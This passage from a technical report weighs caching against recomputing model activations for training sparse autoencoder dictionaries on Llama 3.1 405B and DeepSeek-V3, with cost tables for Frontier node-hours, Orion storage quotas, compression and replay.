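Storing values in eight bits is enough to fit the one-layer cache within the 200 TB quota on Kronos. The cache of all layers exceeds that quota even with both savings, but 1 PB is far easier to request on Orion than 33 PB.

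It is less certain that quality losses stay small when compression and reuse are combined, because replay repeats the same rounding error each time an activation is reused, whereas errors in new activations partly cancel out. Yeung's GPT-2 results suggest that this isn't a serious problem. After about five passes over 20 million tokens, standardised 4-bit storage retained 38.7% of entries, compared with 38.8% when every token was new. Together, the two methods reduced storage about 19-fold relative to keeping every activation in float16.

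Yeung also compared two caches of equal size, one with 20 million tokens in float16 and the other with 79 million in 4-bit values. Dictionaries trained on the two caches agreed equally well with ones trained on new, uncompressed data, so neither the extra precision nor the extra text made a measurable difference at that scale.

The right replay factor depends on the size of the dictionary. At 1,200 distinct activations per entry, a dictionary of 131,072 entries needs 160 million activations, which take up 5.2 TB for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per value. A million-entry dictionary needs about 1.3 billion, or 42 TB. That is only a sixfold reduction from 8 billion tokens, so the eightfold rows in the table slightly overstate the savings for a dictionary of that size.

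### Models above 100 billion parameters

Llama 3.1 405B has 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the replay tests and nearly 300 times as many as Pythia-1.4B. I still expect replay to work in some form for the 405B model, because with 32,000 entries, quality levelled off in the same way at three layers of Llama-3.1 8B and in Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The figure of 1,200 activations per entry is less likely to hold, because each entry for the 405B model has four times as many weights to learn as one for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the larger model probably represents more rare concepts.

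A model's family may matter more for compression than its size. Chen and colleagues found that the largest activations usually grow with model size within a family, but differ far more between families. In the two pairs they compared, the largest activations in mixture-of-experts models were 14 and 23 times smaller than those in dense models of similar size, which is encouraging for compressing activations from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3.

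Extreme values do occur at that scale, however. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, traced them in DeepSeek-R1 to ten of its 15,677 experts, whose outputs reached 616. Switching off those ten reduced the model's average score on reasoning and coding tests from 75.6% to 1.8%. The extreme values are important to the model, so a storage format shouldn't clip them. The peak of 616 is well below Gemma's, although values in the residual stream could be higher than any one expert's output.

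A project can first test compression and reuse on its own model. Yeung's method needs a reference run and four control runs. Testing 8-bit storage, 4-bit storage and replay of 160 million activations adds one run each, for a total of eight. At benchmark speed, a Frontier node takes about eight hours to train a dictionary of 131,072 entries on one billion tokens from one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, so all eight runs would take about 64 node-hours.

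## Storing activations or recomputing them

A project can also rerun the model for every round of training instead of storing activations. On Frontier, one pass of 8 billion tokens through Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly 4,000 node-hours. Storing activations saves the most computation when a project trains many dictionaries on a few layers of a large dense model. It saves the least, and takes the most space, when the project trains dictionaries for every layer together.

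### What one pass costs on Frontier

Running 8 billion tokens through Llama 3.1 405B takes about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, at two operations per active parameter for each token. This leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which add about 1% for texts of 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so it needs about a tenth as many operations. The number of node-hours depends on what fraction of the hardware's peak speed the model reaches.

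| Speed of each node | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark speed (890 trillion operations per second) | 2,000 node-hours | 185 node-hours |
| Half of benchmark speed, about 30% of AMD's rated peak | 4,000 | 370 |
| A third of benchmark speed | 6,100 | 550 |
| 11% of rated peak | 10,000 | 950 |

The last row is based on the one measured harvest of activations from a very large model. Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about 32 billion active parameters, at 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. That is about 900 trillion operations per second. Goodfire doesn't name its GPUs, but if they were Nvidia H100s, this was 11% of their rated peak. Dense models usually use GPUs more efficiently than mixture-of-experts models, so half of benchmark speed is a reasonable but somewhat optimistic assumption for Llama.

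Poor software could use far more resources than any of these rows shows. Goodfire estimates that a job that took six hours would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware with a more naive program. A project should time a short run on a few nodes before deciding whether to store or recompute activations.

A project that needs activations from only one layer can stop the forward pass at that layer. Running Llama through layer 63 of 126 takes about 2,000 node-hours, compared with 4,000 for the full model.

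### Google's case for storing

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They don't show the calculation, but they expect the result to hold in general. They say regenerating makes more sense when disk space has a hard limit, when the disks are too slow to feed the training, or when the settings are known in advance.

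The Gemma Scope team wanted to avoid repeated passes because they could have taken so much computing. The whole project used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, or roughly 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Running the Gemma models once over all the text takes only about 1.5% of that, counted the same way as for Llama. But a separate pass for each of the roughly 2,000 dictionaries could have taken up to two and a half times as much computing as the whole project. Training many dictionaries during each pass would have avoided most of this computing, so it matters whether the settings are known in advance.

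Public prices allow a rough check of the tenfold claim. The forum post *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes* puts Amazon S3 storage at about $0.79 per terabyte per day. Buying the 400 PB system that Argonne considered would cost much less, about 2.4 cents per terabyte per day if it lasted five years, excluding electricity and staff. The table assumes that a node-hour costs $10 and that each node runs at half its benchmark speed.

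| Cache of 8 billion tokens | Size | Regenerating once | 10 days on S3 | 10 days on owned disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, one site, four-byte values | 115 TB | $900 | $910 | $28 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one layer | 115 TB | $3,700 | $910 | $28 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all layers | 7.0 PB | $3,700 | $55,000 | $1,700 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one layer | 262 TB | $40,000 | $2,100 | $63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, all layers | 33 PB | $40,000 | $260,000 | $7,900 |

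On owned disks, Google's claim holds easily for one site over 10 days. Over 100 days, it still holds for one layer of either large model, but regenerating Gemma's activations costs only about three times as much as storing them. Google may have had cheaper disks than Argonne's or put a higher price on its computing.

The claim doesn't hold for whole models. Keeping every layer of Llama on owned disks for 100 days would cost about twice as much as another pass, and on S3 even 10 days would cost more than six times as much. Lieberum and colleagues were right to store activations, given how they wanted to work, but their rule doesn't apply to a project that can train on all the layers during a single pass.

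### Reproducing and sharing results

S3 is an example of object storage, which keeps files in a large shared pool that programs reach over the network. Tilde Research's *Activault* is an open-source tool for saving activations there. Its developers compare it with the alternatives as follows:

| | Computing during training | Local disk | Activault on object storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work repeated between runs | All of it | None | None |
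| Reproducibility | Poor | Good | Guaranteed |
| Sharing with others | Impossible after training | Very hard | Easy |
| Storage cost | None | Very high | Low |
| Available space | Not needed | Very little | Plenty |

Tilde Research gives no measurements for these ratings or for its claim that Activault makes managing activations 4 to 8 times cheaper. It also warns that large jobs can be slow and expensive and advises users to compute in the same data centre as their storage to avoid transfer fees.

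Orion doesn't fit neatly into the table because it is fast and costs a project no money, but only colleagues on the same machine can read the files. When Tilde Research's developers tried faster software for running the model, the uploads fell far behind and the job finished no sooner. Orion removes that bottleneck, since each node can easily write the 0.2 GB/s of activations that a single layer produces.

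The reproducibility rating is fair for exact copies. Regenerated activations may differ slightly in rounding if the software has changed, and in Yeung's tests, differences that small replaced many of a dictionary's entries. The new dictionary should be about as good as the old one, but anyone who has published findings about particular entries would need the original dictionary or the original activations.

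Sharing is a stronger reason to store activations of very large models. Training a dictionary for one layer takes much less hardware than running Llama 3.1 405B, so a shared cache would let groups that can't run the model train dictionaries for it.

The forum post describes a small-scale example of this, a public S3 cache of GPT-2 activations for 678 million tokens. Training a dictionary of 24,576 entries on 300 million of those tokens took 26 minutes on one small cloud machine, not counting the time to generate the activations. An unusual SAE design, which sends each activation to only one part of the dictionary, made training about ten times faster. An ordinary SAE on the same machine read only about 50 MB/s, so its GPU would have been the bottleneck with or without a cache.

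### Training while the model runs

Recomputing frees a project from quotas and purges. It can also change the text or the recorded sites between rounds.

*Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, a software library from the research group EleutherAI, generates activations during training and saves none to disk. One of its example commands trains a dictionary for every second layer of Llama 3 8B in a single run, with different GPUs handling different layers. The group acknowledges that trying new settings is slower this way, and lists caching as a feature it would like to add.

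Llama 3.1 405B needs its own group of nodes, which would send each layer's activations to the nodes training on that layer. The training nodes would keep the activations in a rolling buffer in ordinary memory, and would refill and reshuffle it as in the design by He and colleagues.

If the buffer fills up, the model has to pause, and if it runs low, training has to wait. A larger buffer covers longer interruptions, but it can't fix a lasting difference in speed between the model and training. The project has to divide its nodes between the two so that their speeds match. The table assumes dense training and the same share of benchmark speed for both groups of nodes.

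| Training on live activations | Model nodes needed per training node |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, one layer, 131,072 entries | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one layer, 1,048,576 entries | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, all 126 layers, 131,072 entries each | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one layer, 131,072 entries | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one layer, 1,048,576 entries | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all 61 layers, 131,072 entries each | 0.11 |

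When only one small dictionary is trained, nearly all of the compute goes into running Llama. With a dictionary on every layer, running the model adds 25% to the compute needed for dictionary training for Llama and 11% for DeepSeek-V3, because one pass supplies activations to every dictionary. Storage grows with each layer recorded, while a full pass takes the same compute however many layers are used. If sparse kernels made dictionary training faster, up to six times as many nodes would be needed to run the model.

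Training could also use each activation several times before discarding it. With eight uses, one small Llama dictionary would need about four model nodes per training node instead of 31. Koriagin and colleagues tested repeated passes over a fixed set and left a gradually refreshed buffer for future work. Using an activation eight times in quick succession may train the dictionary less effectively than spreading those uses over a whole run.

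When several dictionaries train on the same live stream of activations and no copy is stored, a run that crashes or falls behind either holds up all the others or loses the activations it missed. In Gemma Scope, such a run could read the missed batches from disk.

Memory also constrains cross-layer transcoders. A million tokens of MLP inputs and outputs from every layer of Llama take 8.3 TB, or 200 GB on each of 41 nodes. That is manageable for a large job, and that much memory is much easier to get than the 66 PB of storage a full transcoder cache would need.

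### When a cache pays for itself

The choice between storing activations and recomputing them depends on how many times the project would otherwise have to run the model, which can be much smaller than the number of dictionaries. Training dictionaries at five sparsity levels takes one pass if they all train together on one stream, but five if the researchers choose each level after seeing the last result.

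Let k be the number of rounds. Writing the cache adds a fraction w to the node-hours of the first pass, and waiting for data from disk costs a fraction r of a pass in each round. A cache then saves node-hours if

$$k > \frac{1 + w}{1 - r}$$

If writing makes the harvest take 50% longer and each round loses 10% of a pass waiting for data, the threshold is 1.7 rounds, so the cache saves time overall by the second round. If reading takes almost no time, two rounds are enough unless writing doubles the harvest time.

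*CLT-Forge* also reports a break-even point, but in elapsed time, so it comes sooner when more machines generate the cache in parallel. A project whose budget is in node-hours gets no such benefit, because ten nodes running for one hour use the same number of node-hours as one node running for ten hours.

*CLT-Forge* recommends computing activations live for rapid experiments with designs and settings, whereas Lieberum and colleagues saved activations to experiment faster. Both can be right, because a short trial may use too few tokens to justify setting up a cache, while repeated full-length runs on the same layer do justify it.

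Breaking even doesn't mean saving much, because a cache does nothing to reduce the cost of training the dictionaries. Koriagin and colleagues give a formula that compares the total computing with and without a stored set. Extended to k rounds over the same tokens, it becomes

$$\frac{k\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{C_{\text{gen}} + k\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

where C<sub>gen</sub> is the cost of generating activations for one token and C<sub>SAE</sub> is the cost of training on them. Over five rounds, a project without a cache would use 4.5 times as much computing for a 131,072-entry dictionary on one layer of Llama. For dictionaries of that size on every layer, it would use only 1.2 times as much, or 1.1 times for DeepSeek-V3.

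If a smaller replayed set is good enough, storing activations can save computing even in the first round. With one eighth of the tokens, the model's share of the work falls from 4,000 node-hours to about 500. A run on one layer of Llama with 131,072 entries would then need about 6.6 times less computing in total, according to Koriagin and colleagues' original formula. They didn't measure running times, so delays in reading data could reduce the gain.

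### Disk and compute at a public centre

Google can compare the costs of disks and processors in dollars because it pays for both. A project at Oak Ridge receives a fixed number of node-hours and disk space that OLCF limits by quota and the 90-day purge. It can't exchange one for more of the other, so whether it should store or recompute activations depends on which will run out first.

Suppose a team has 10,000 node-hours and a 300 TB storage quota, and wants to train five dictionaries of 131,072 entries, one after another, on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 405B. Rerunning the model for each dictionary would take about 10,800 node-hours, which exceeds the team's allocation. Caching the activations would reduce the total to about 2,700 node-hours, and the 262 TB cache would fit within the quota.

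A project with 150,000 node-hours and the default 50 TB of storage should recompute activations if it wants five sparsity levels for every layer. Training the 630 dictionaries takes about 81,000 node-hours. Running the model separately for each level adds 20,000, compared with 4,000 for a single pass that fills a cache. The cache would save 16,000 node-hours, but it would require a 33 PB quota exception, which is much harder to get. Training all five levels in one pass avoids both the extra passes and the cache. The dictionaries would then need the GPU memory of about 85 nodes, although the project would use more nodes to finish sooner.

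The choice also matters to OLCF because other projects need the same machine. Four extra passes of Llama would occupy all of Frontier for about 1.6 hours. Storing all 126 layers for 100 days takes up 5% of Orion's disks, which is equivalent to using the entire disk tier for five days. Storing one layer for the same period is equivalent to using the entire tier for less than an hour. Some of that space might otherwise go unused, but these figures still suggest that OLCF should readily approve single-layer caches and scrutinize requests for whole-model ones.

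### Caching a few layers and recomputing the rest

Most projects don't need to experiment equally on every layer. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues chose four layers in each model, between 25% and 85% of the way through. They trained dictionaries of four sizes at three sparsity levels on the residual stream of those layers. The standard set for every layer had only two sizes and two sparsity levels.

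They stored activations on a huge scale anyway, but a project with less disk could cache only the layers it wants to study closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, it could proceed like this:

1. Run the model over 1 billion tokens and save four layers. This takes about 500 node-hours and 131 TB, or 66 TB with 8-bit values.
2. Use the cache to choose the dictionary size, learning rate and sparsity levels.
3. Run the model over 8 billion tokens and train dictionaries for all the layers during that pass, which takes about 4,000 node-hours for the model itself.

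The project would run the model for about 4,500 node-hours in total, only 500 more than it would need to fill the 33 PB cache.

The plan depends on settings from four layers working on the other 122. Activation sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers, and Lieberum and colleagues found that rescaling activations to the same average size makes settings transfer more reliably. McDougall and colleagues replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one that steers training towards a chosen number of active entries. A project that can set the sparsity directly has less need to try several values of λ, and so less need for a cache.

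Some layers' dictionaries may still turn out badly, so the project could save a random sample of 160 million activations from each layer during the long pass. The samples would take 661 TB in total, or about half that in 8-bit form. If the replay results from smaller models hold for Llama, each layer's sample would be enough to retrain a failed dictionary of about 131,072 entries without running the model again.
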